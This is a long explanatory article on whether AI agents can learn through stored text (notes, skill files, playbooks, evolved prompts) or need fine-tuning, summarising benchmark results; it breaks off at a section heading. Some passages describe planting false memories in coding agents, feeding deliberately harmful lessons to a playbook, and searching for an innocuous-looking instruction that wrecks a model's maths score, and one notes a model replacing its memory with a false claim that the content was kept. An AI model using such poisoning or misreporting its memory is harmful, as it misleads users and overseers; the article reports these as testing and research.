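# Can AI agents learn by retrieval alone, or do they need fine-tuning?

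## Two places where an agent can store what it learns

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses again. The program, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools and decides what text the model receives. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare documents, and this work often involves facts and procedures that the model's original training did not include. An agent can store these in a collection of text outside the model, which the harness searches when a later task comes in, or in the model itself, through further training that changes the numbers inside it.

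A neural network consists of a very large number of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network produces useful output. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so an ordinary conversation with a released model doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that an assistant that seems to remember its user is looking up the details in a separate database. The article compares it to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his skin. Anyone who runs an agent has to decide whether such notes are good enough.

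### Reading and retraining

A model with fixed weights can still learn a task from its input. The input has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens. They typically filled the window with 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, followed by a new case for GPT-3 to complete. This is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with a batch of examples in its window. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. According to Transformer, several newer models have windows of one to two million tokens. However, whatever a model learns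 from its window is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it.

Retrieval keeps text in a lasting store and selects the parts relevant to each question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. They computed a vector for each passage, a list of numbers close to the vectors of questions the passage might answer. For each new question, the system fetched the best-matching passages and gave them to the model along with the question. To test whether the stored text determined the answers, they asked who held 82 leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018 with the Wikipedia copy from the right year, but only 12% and 4% with the copy from the wrong year. They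 did not retrain the model between runs. They had fine-tuned it beforehand to use retrieved passages, but general-purpose models no longer need this for each new store.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, a trainer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of example outputs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, including GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and a checker scores each attempt. The update then makes the above-average attempts more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

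Either kind of training can work on all the weights or on a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter beside them. Suppose a weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then changes only the 65,536 numbers in *B* and *A*. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

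### One correction by both routes

Suppose a coding agent tries to release a new version of a company's payments service by running the release script right away. An engineer stops it because the company first applies the database change to a test copy of the system, then waits for the on-call engineer to approve the release.

On the first route, the agent writes this down. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes the usual loop for text memory, in which the system extracts key points from the conversation, stores them, retrieves the relevant ones when a new request arrives, and inserts them in the prompt. Here the entry might read "Payments service: run the database change on the test copy, get approval from the on-call engineer, then release." When a colleague asks for another release a week later, the agent starts with an empty context window, but the harness finds the entry and the agent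 follows it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple version of this. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent writes itself notes based on users' corrections, and people write separate instruction files. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. Anthropic says that the model treats the notes and instruction files as context and that nothing forces it to follow them. To prevent unapproved releases, a company has to install a hook, a small program that blocks the release command whatever the model decides.

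*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists four conditions for a stored note to help an agent: the note has to remain in memory, the search has to find it, the agent has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. The survey also proposes running the same agent with its memory and with its memory wiped, and counting only the difference in results as learning.

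The second route starts from the same correction, but a single remark is too little to train on. A person or program has to expand it, perhaps into several hundred release requests with the correct sequence of steps written out, or into a simulated release system that gives a reward only when the steps come in order. After training, the agent follows the procedure without needing a note in storage or in its context window. It may also apply the procedure to services that nobody mentioned, which is useful if the rule holds for them but a problem if it doesn't. It is hard to tell how far the change extends without testing cases.

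| What the company wants to do | Note in a text store | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lesson | Open the entry | Read the training examples and test the agent; the changed numbers have no plain reading |
| Edit it when the approver changes | Rewrite one line | Train again, then check that the old habit has gone |
| Delete this lesson only | Remove the entry and any summaries made from it | Detach the adapter, if the lesson has one to itself; otherwise there is no single record to remove |
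| Undo all learning since release | Empty the store | Reload the original weights, if someone kept them |

### What makes a text store inspectable

Stored text is easier to inspect and change than weights, mainly because people can read and write it, as Lewis and colleagues noted in 2020. It matters just as much that the entries are separate, so each can carry its source and date, and an owner can remove one without disturbing the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that if retrieval turns up something harmful, the company can delete the document, whereas learning in the weights alters the model itself. It therefore also matters whether competition will push companies from text towards weights.

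GitHub has built several such controls into the memory of its Copilot coding agents. Repository owners can review and delete entries, and GitHub (2026) set them to expire after 28 days. Before the agent saves an entry, its permission prompt now shows whether only the user or every contributor will see it. Entries also cite the code they describe. GitHub tested these citations by planting false memories that contradicted the code and pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent places in it. In every case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries. This is encouraging for facts about code, but the rule about the on-call engineer may have no line of code to check it against.

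A readable store can still be wrong. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents which keep rewriting their own lessons group unlike episodes together and overgeneralise, and that each rewrite builds on the errors of the last. The payments note might shrink to "always get approval before a change", and the agent would then ask the on-call engineer to approve even spelling corrections. A person can see what happened, but only by opening the file. An old note can also go unused without being deleted, because as the store grows it may rank too low for the search to return it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

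An update to an agent is legible if a person can read and understand it, and bounded if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the version its developers tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, treats both properties as matters of degree and describes updates that are neither legible nor bounded as the most dangerous. Storing updates as text helps make them legible but doesn't guarantee that they are bounded. Months of accumulated notes can change an agent's behaviour a good deal, although emptying the store restores the tested model.

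### What counts as retrieval-only

Retrieval-only adaptation covers any method that changes what an agent can do by changing the text it stores and reads, while the model's weights stay fixed. The notes above are the simplest example. A skill file contains instructions for one type of task, and the harness loads it for those tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a line of research that treats these files as the learnable part of a frozen agent. Other agents keep past cases, retrieve one that resembles the new problem and adapt its solution. A playbook is a running text of lessons that the agent edits after tasks and reads before later ones. In ACE, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the agent edits the playbook by adding, keeping or dropping individual entries.

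Some systems use both places. They keep the main model frozen but train a separate component to choose which case to fetch, so a little learning happens in weights. Memory stored as activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it reads, is harder to classify. *Memorilla* (2026) encodes each document once into activations and stores them. For each query, a trained module turns the store into a few "soft tokens", inputs that don't correspond to words, which a frozen language model takes in with the question. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, an agent with this memory completed 37.5% of unseen games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent with its full history in the context window.

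That system retrieves, and its language model's weights never change, but nobody can open an entry and correct the name of the approver. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore puts activations in a category of their own. It notes that saving them to disk does not turn them into text, since only the model that produced them can use them. Activations fall outside retrieval-only adaptation as defined here, and inspecting them is more like inspecting weights than reading notes.

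### Learning without losing what came before

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use. Researchers long took it to mean training a network on one task after another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, now lets the improvement sit in the weights or in the harness, and the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a compact formula for both. Let θ stand for the weights, *s* for everything the harness keeps, and *e* for new experience. A learning step is then an update *U* with

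(θ, *s*) → *U*(θ, *s*, *e*) = (θ′, *s*′).

A retrieval-only agent leaves θ unchanged (θ′ = θ), so all its learning is in the step from *s* to *s*′. Some writers, including Transformer, would not call this learning. Someone choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning needs to know whether the agent does better next time.

The definition usually also requires the agent to keep its useful earlier abilities. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of those abilities when training on new material overwrites them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures forgetting by testing an agent on each task just after it has learned that task and again after it has learned all the later ones. The average change in performance is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting.

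The best-known account of why a learner might want two stores comes from neuroscience. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) started from the finding that patients with damage to the hippocampus lose recent memories but keep remote ones. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and that the cortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays them. To argue that a learner needs both, they took a simulated network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them fast but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old material, it learned much more slowly but with almost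 no damage to what it already knew. Slow, mixed training also let the network find what related things have in common, so after learning only that a sparrow is a bird, it could give most of a sparrow's other properties. Keeping memories strictly apart prevents interference but loses this ability to generalize, so they argued for a fast store for particular cases and a slow one for general patterns. The parallel with agents is loose, since the hippocampus also learns by changing connections and contains no readable notes, but the theory has inspired methods that store lessons first and train them into the weights later.

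### Three things an agent might need to learn

"Can it learn by retrieval?" has different answers for different kinds of learning, and the release procedure contains three of them.

A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task. For a database change, that means running it, reading the output, noticing if it failed halfway, and recovering. Written instructions can list these steps. The question is whether an agent that reads good instructions performs as reliably as one trained on the task, including in situations the instructions don't cover.

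An abstraction is a general rule or pattern behind particular cases. The rule behind the payments procedure is something like "first try a hard-to-reverse change where failure would do little harm". An agent that has grasped this would be careful with a customer mailing list or a firewall setting, though no stored note mentions either. The questions here are whether the agent can apply the rule to a case that looks nothing like the ones in its store, and whether the search would return the right note.

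Domain expertise is a large body of connected knowledge about one field or organisation, such as which services depend on payments, what the auditors require, and why an exception was made last year. Retrieval handles a single missing fact well, as the test with world leaders showed. It is harder to say whether an agent can match an expert's judgement when the answer depends on many facts and no single passage contains it.

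## Teaching an agent skills through text while its weights stay fixed

An agent with fixed weights gets better at a kind of task only if its harness turns past attempts into text that helps with later ones. Most systems follow roughly the same steps. The agent attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a lesson and merges it with the lessons it already has. When a similar task comes up, the harness or the agent finds the lesson, and the agent applies it. Each step can fail, and the failures look alike from outside. If a coding agent repeats a mistake, such as skipping the test copy, it may have no note about it, a note too vague to help, or a good note that it never opened.

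### From an attempt to a lesson

A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the task, the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. An agent can practise on training tasks before anyone relies on it, or learn from real tasks as they arrive. Practice lets it try the same task several times, and mistakes do little harm. Either way, it needs some successes to learn from. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) gave several models a memory of their own past solutions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, solved so few hard problems that its memory filled up with flawed strategies. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, it did worse with the memory than without it.

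Feedback can come from a correct answer, from the environment (a test passes, a script crashes) or from the model's own assessment of its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, measured how much the source matters for ACE, their playbook method. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Practice with correct answers raised its average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, and practice without them still raised it to 57.2%, because the agent can see when its code fails. In FiNER, a model sorts items in company filings into 139 categories, and a wrong category produces no error message. When the agent updated its playbook during the test, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them. Similarly, the release agent can learn from a script crash by itself, but someone has to tell it when it should have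 waited for approval.

The lesson can be the raw trajectory, a short summary, a full procedure or a piece of working code. Summaries tend to become vague. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier automatic prompt-writing system that kept revising its instructions for testing software and kept producing lines too generic to teach a programmer anything, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *SkillGen* that summarised insights are often too abstract to guide individual decisions in a long task. For each useful action, their system stores what usually comes before and after it. Before "go to cabinet", for example, the agent typically examines the countertop, and afterwards it opens the cabinet. The system identifies useful actions by giving credit to the steps that led to each completed subgoal. At every step, the agent receives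 the relevant entry, along with one short example of a successful sequence.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights completed 55.2% of the tasks with step-level skills and 5.2% with a method that summarises insights. The same model's scores were much closer in BabyAI, a navigation game on a grid, at 31.2% and 27.7%, so the benefit of detail depends a good deal on the task.

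A specific lesson can still be bad for the next task. "Run the database change on the test copy" is good advice for payments, but an agent that applies it to a service with no test copy may waste an hour building one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) examined lessons that agents wrote after finishing an episode. It found that keeping only the lessons that improved the episode they came from was not enough for stable improvement, since those lessons can do harm elsewhere. Narrowing the scope of a harmful lesson sometimes repaired it.

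### Merging lessons without losing them

Once an agent has stored many lessons, it needs a way to combine them and discard some. The simplest is to give the model the whole file after each task and ask for a new version. Zhang and colleagues found that a single rewrite can erase most of the memory, which they call context collapse. In their test on AppWorld, the memory held 18,282 tokens after 60 updates, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

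Suzgun and colleagues noticed a related problem. Models read long texts better than they reproduce them. When a model has to copy out its memory with one change, it sometimes replaces the earlier content with a note that the content is preserved. The lessons are then lost unless the harness kept an older version.

Adding lessons without ever removing any avoids this, but the file grows until the agent can't read all of it. ACE compromises by editing single entries.

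### Finding a lesson and following it

A short file can go into the context window whole. With a larger collection, the harness may search for entries that resemble the task, or the agent may run the search itself. With skill files, the agent usually sees each skill's name and a one-line description first, then decides which files to open.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested these stages separately. The study took 84 tasks with expert-written skill files from the benchmark introduced in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and collected 34,198 public skills on many subjects. It then made the agent's situation more realistic step by step. The figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, with three attempts at each task.

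| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The expert skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The expert skills, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
| The expert skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent found in the large collection, which included the expert skills | 40.1% |
| Whatever it found after the expert skills had gone from the collection | 38.4% |
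| None | 35.4% |

Skills added 20 points under ideal conditions and 3 points under the most realistic ones. Part of the loss came from search, since even the best method put only about two-thirds of the right skills in its first five results. But much of the loss appeared before search was needed. Claude loaded all of the expert skills in only 49% of its runs when its folder contained nothing else, and in 31% when the folder also contained distractors.

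Loading a skill doesn't guarantee better results either. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, loaded skills far more readily than Claude, but telling it to load every skill barely changed its score (38.5% against 38.9%). When only loosely related skills were available, Kimi and a Qwen model both did slightly worse than with none, apparently because they spent effort on unhelpful instructions.

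*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) studied the same problem by altering agents' stored experience. The agents reliably depended on raw trajectories but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons. Some of the lessons were too vague to use, and on some tasks the model kept to its existing approach. A company can run a similar check by changing an important note and seeing whether its agent's behaviour changes.

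Liu and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the agent try the task once, compare the skills it had found with what happened, and write a new skill for that task from the useful parts. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the expert skills, but made little difference when it didn't (38.4% before, 37.9% after). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that has no skills of its own, retrieval alone raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, and rewriting raised it to 65.5%. So rewriting can improve useful material, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the collection lacks, and it requires an extra attempt at every task.

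### Notes that the agent rewrites after every task

Dynamic Cheatsheet is the simplest of the methods that automate the whole loop. The agent works through a series of problems *x*₁, *x*₂, … with a memory *M* that starts empty. For each problem it does two things:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Gen is the model prompted to solve the problem using the memory. Cur is usually the same model prompted to update the memory by keeping what seems correct and reusable, fixing or removing what doesn't, and keeping the memory short. Cur never sees the right answer, so it has to judge the solution itself. A second version first retrieves the three most similar earlier problems and the model's answers to them, uses these to update the memory, and then solves the new problem.

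The best-known result is from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles without the method and 99% with the retrieving version. Early in the series, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and from then on it retrieved the program and ran it. With the same instructions but a memory that always stayed empty, it solved 19%, so most of the gain came from the memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 12% to 14% with the same method, because it kept doing the arithmetic itself and never stored a general procedure.

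On 133 AIME mathematics problems from 2020 to 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, but it already reached 30.1% with an empty memory and the advice on problem-solving and using Python. About 23 of the 34 points therefore came from better standing instructions, and about 10 from anything Claude learned while working through the problems. GPT-4o gained less than one point from memory on the same problems (24.1% to 24.8%). On a set of professional engineering questions, its score fell from 53.2% to 51.2% with one version and 44.0% with the other.

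These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now, but the pattern is still informative. Memory helped most where the tasks were very similar and one good trick solved nearly all of them.

### A playbook that changes one entry at a time

ACE still uses self-written notes, but the model no longer rewrites them. The playbook is a list of entries, each with an identifier, a short text and two counters for how often the entry has helped or misled the agent. In the payments example, entry 41 might read "get approval from the on-call engineer before releasing payments" and have counts of six helpful uses and no harmful ones.

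The work is split among three roles, all filled by DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context window and marks the entries that helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the trajectory and the feedback, with up to five rounds of revision. The Curator turns these lessons into a few proposed entries. An ordinary program then appends new entries, updates existing ones in place, and removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing the entries' embedding vectors. The rest of the playbook stays word for word the same, so one careless rewrite can't wipe it out.

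After practice on AppWorld, ACE scored 59.4%, compared with 46.0% for an agent that had worked examples in its prompt. When the agents had to learn during the test itself, without correct answers, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%. With correct answers to learn from, ACE raised average accuracy on two financial tasks, including FiNER, from 69.1% to 81.9%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the separate Reflector and the repeated passes over the practice tasks, ACE still scored 55.1% on AppWorld. A much simpler system that writes down lessons and retains them therefore keeps most of the improvement.

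ACE depends on a model that can draw sensible lessons. It tolerated some bad lessons, but the agent ended up below its starting score when the experimenters supplied deliberately harmful ones at every update. Each playbook also served a single domain, so the experiments did not test what happens when one domain follows another. Newer methods of this kind need less practice. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with about a fifth as many attempts.

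### Prompts that compete on practice tasks

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat the instructions in an agent's prompt as the thing to improve, and they let different versions compete. An agent may have several prompts, for instance one for writing search queries and one for composing the answer. GEPA changes one of them at a time:

1. Divide the practice tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the original prompts on every task in the selection set.
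2. Choose a version from the pool and run it on a small batch from the feedback set.
3. Show a model the current prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. Ask it what went wrong and have it revise the prompt.
4. Run the revised version on the same batch. If the score hasn't improved, discard it. If it has, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
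5. When the budget of attempts runs out, return the version with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA chooses which version to revise based on the selection tasks each version leads on, meaning those where no other version scores higher. It first drops any version that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It then picks among the remaining leaders with a probability proportional to the number of tasks each leads on. If version A leads on six tasks, B on three and C on one, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. C can still be chosen even if its average is poor, because it may contain the one instruction that handles an awkward case. In a comparison on four tasks, always revising the version with the best average raised the score from 48.84 to 54.89, whereas GEPA's rule raised it to 61.28.

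The resulting prompts are readable and fairly detailed. In one task, HotpotQA, the agent searches twice to answer questions that draw on several documents. The original prompt for the second search was a single line that named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA's version includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the question is about the population of a region and the first search has found only a parish, the agent should search for the region by name.

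Agrawal and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO, a method that makes the better of several attempts more likely, using 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions across several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
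| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about six points on average, with about a sixth as many attempts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer attempts is for the best case, IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 attempts. Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Its average lead on the other four tasks is less than one point, and on one of them, AIME-2025, GRPO is six points ahead.

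This makes sense if some skills are easier to put into words than others. A page of text can explain how to write a good second search query, but mostly not how to solve competition mathematics, where practice that changed the weights helped more. The evidence on mathematics is thin, though, because AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. It is also odd that 24,000 attempts with GRPO barely improved the model on HotpotQA. Training all the weights instead of an adapter gave similar results, but a different training recipe might have done better, and a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards.

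Another advantage of GEPA is that it produces text, which other models can use. Prompts it evolved with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 53.03 to 62.03, close to the 65.22 GEPA reached by working with GPT-4.1 Mini directly. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained for. But on AppWorld, GEPA scored 46.4% against ACE's 59.4% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. An agent that operates many apps needs many small facts, and a compact set of instructions may be too short to hold them.

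Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. The resulting instruction mixed the formatting rule with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The share of correct answers fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. Although the edit was easy to read, hardly anyone would have predicted such a large effect from reading it.

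### Skills from experts and skills from the model

In each of these methods the agent writes its own lessons. A company could also ask its specialists to write them, and the benchmark by Li and colleagues measures how much that can help. Its 87 tasks cover eight fields, from natural science to office work, and most would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with skill files written by human experts and a program that checks the result. The skill files had to teach a type of task without containing the answer to the one being tested. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the skills.

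Expert skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models have seen far more material in training. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weakest models in the test, passed 34.9% of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the much stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them.

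These results come from good skills on tasks that suit them. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for skills in public collections. Liu and colleagues also object that some of the skills nearly spell out the solution. For a task about counting flood days at river stations, the three skills give the data service to call, the exact address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. Li and colleagues did screen out skills that contained expected outputs or commands from the model solution, but a skill can pass that screen and still supply all the information that is hard to find. Such skills still help a company that wants the job done, though the 16.6-point gain is weak evidence of how well an agent would cope with skills for neighbouring tasks.

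Skills that the model wrote for itself lowered its scores. In a separate test with three of the combinations, one session of the agent read the task and wrote skill files for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those files. Scores were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while expert skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points for the same three combinations. Sometimes the second session never found the files, sometimes writing the skills interfered with solving the task, and sometimes the files contained errors stated with confidence.

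*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which the loss was only 1.3 points. The two versions differ in both models and tasks.

*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that several tasks were added or removed between versions, and that the instructions or skills for others changed. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, though neither shows any benefit.

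In this test, the model wrote its skills before attempting anything and without feedback, so it skipped the first two steps of the loop. The result is evidence against asking a model to write down what it already knows, but not against ACE or GEPA, where every lesson comes from an attempt and a score.

Expert skills can also lower the pass rate, as they did on 13 of the 87 tasks. Typically the skill file prescribed one correct but heavy procedure, and the agent followed it where its usual, simpler approach would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest that every skill file state when its procedure applies and offer a lighter alternative.

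Length also matters, as compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. This result conflicts less than it seems to with Zhang and colleagues' argument that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed contexts. The skills that helped most contained scripts with sensible default settings, the quirks of a data source or the exact file format that the checker expected. ACE's entries are of the same kind, since each comes from an attempt at a similar task. In both cases the useful text is detail that the model couldn't have guessed, which is hard to find in a complete manual.

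### What a skill library adds over a hundred tasks

An agent meets one task after another, and most of them have no expert skill file. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ContinualSkillBench* to test agents in this situation, with 100 tasks each in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. They drew the tasks from a pool of about 30,000, had a model judge which tasks would be good preparation for which others, and arranged each series from easy to hard. The finance series, for example, starts with calculations, moves on to market analysis and ends with strategic decisions. About 70% of the tasks call for at least one core skill that an earlier task also needed, but on average the earlier tasks cover only about a third of a task's core skills.

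After each task, the agent received the evaluator's feedback and could create or revise skill files for use on the next task. For comparison, the same agent did every task with its history and skills wiped each time. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the normalised reward is the average over tasks on which the agent produced a valid output in every setting compared.

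Working in sequence improved the normalised reward in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The exception was Opus 4.7 in mathematics, where the reward fell by 0.008. The average gain was 0.078, or about 17%. If invalid outputs count as well, 13 of the 15 combinations improved. GPT-5.3-Codex gained most (0.098), followed by GPT-4o (0.077) and Opus 4.7 (0.058). Among the domains, the average gain was largest in healthcare (0.149), about twice that in second-placed finance, and smallest in mathematics (0.052).

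Unlike an isolated agent, an agent that works through tasks in sequence has its skill files and a history of earlier tasks with feedback. To separate the effects of the two, Guan and colleagues tested two models in three domains under a third condition, in which the agent kept the history and feedback but could not write skills.

| Normalised reward | Isolated tasks | History and feedback kept | Skill library as well |
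|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Mean | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

On average, the whole gain came from keeping the history and feedback, and the skill library added nothing further. Results were better with the library in three of the six rows and worse in the other three.

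The results differed by kind of task, which the averages don't show. On tasks that required an exact match, the agent with a library did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, which a model graded against a list of criteria, the agent without a library did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills make an agent more consistent on fixed procedures but make it follow earlier solutions too closely when the task calls for judgement. So a release procedure belongs in a skill file, but an agent that drafts legal opinions may get more from reading its past drafts and the comments on them.

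The result also appears to conflict with an earlier one. When Suzgun and colleagues put the full history into the context window on the 2024 AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7%, compared with 50.0% with curated notes, and GPT-4o scored 6.7%, lower than with no memory. This may be because their history contained the model's answers but no feedback on whether they were right, and because the models were older and probably worse at using a long context. If so, a plain record of past work is enough only when the model is strong and the record includes how each attempt turned out.

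Skill libraries can still be useful despite the ablation result. A history of a hundred tasks is long, and after a thousand it may no longer fit in the context window. A library is shorter, a person can review it, and a second agent can use it, though the benchmark measured none of these advantages. The quality of the library also varies with the model. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because it tended to store a narrow new skill for each task instead of merging related ones.

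It is less clear what the agents learned. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with an exact answer rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without a library. Some of that gain may come from better medical reasoning, and some from learning what form of answer the evaluator accepts, which feedback would reveal within a few tasks. The study shows that an agent with fixed weights can improve over a hundred tasks, but it had no fine-tuning arm, so it doesn't show whether training on the same tasks and feedback would have improved the agent more.

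## Changing the weights, and testing both routes on the same tasks

A company with records of a hundred finished tasks and the feedback on them could also train its model on those records, which would adjust the model's billions of weights. Some training methods use worked answers, some use scores and some use plain documents. The methods differ a good deal in how much of its earlier ability the model keeps.

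### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to show the model what to do. For a task *x* and a demonstrated answer with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token. The loss falls as the demonstrated answer becomes more likely. A log of a botched release is no use here until someone writes out what the agent should have done.

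The formula has no term for what the model could do before. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected prompts that Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, answered correctly. They then trained it to label the sentiment of sentences with codes. Afterwards, it got 92.4% of the codes right but answered only 5.4% of the old prompts correctly. They had trained only an adapter, which leaves the original weights intact, but this doesn't prevent the forgetting while the adapter is in use.

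The best simple remedy was replay, mixing old examples into the new training data. With about one old example for every nine new ones, the model kept 97.8% of its old answers and learned the codes slightly better (93.8%).

These figures come from a set of 23 old prompts, mostly about following a format, and the damage varied with the new task. When the model learned to label sentiment in ordinary words, it kept 47.8% of the same set without replay. On a separate set of old prompts, it kept 99.4% without replay and 90.4% with it. A company that fine-tunes an agent therefore has to test the abilities it cares about, because it can't assume that the agent will forget badly or that replay will protect abilities left out of the replay.

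### Learning from scores

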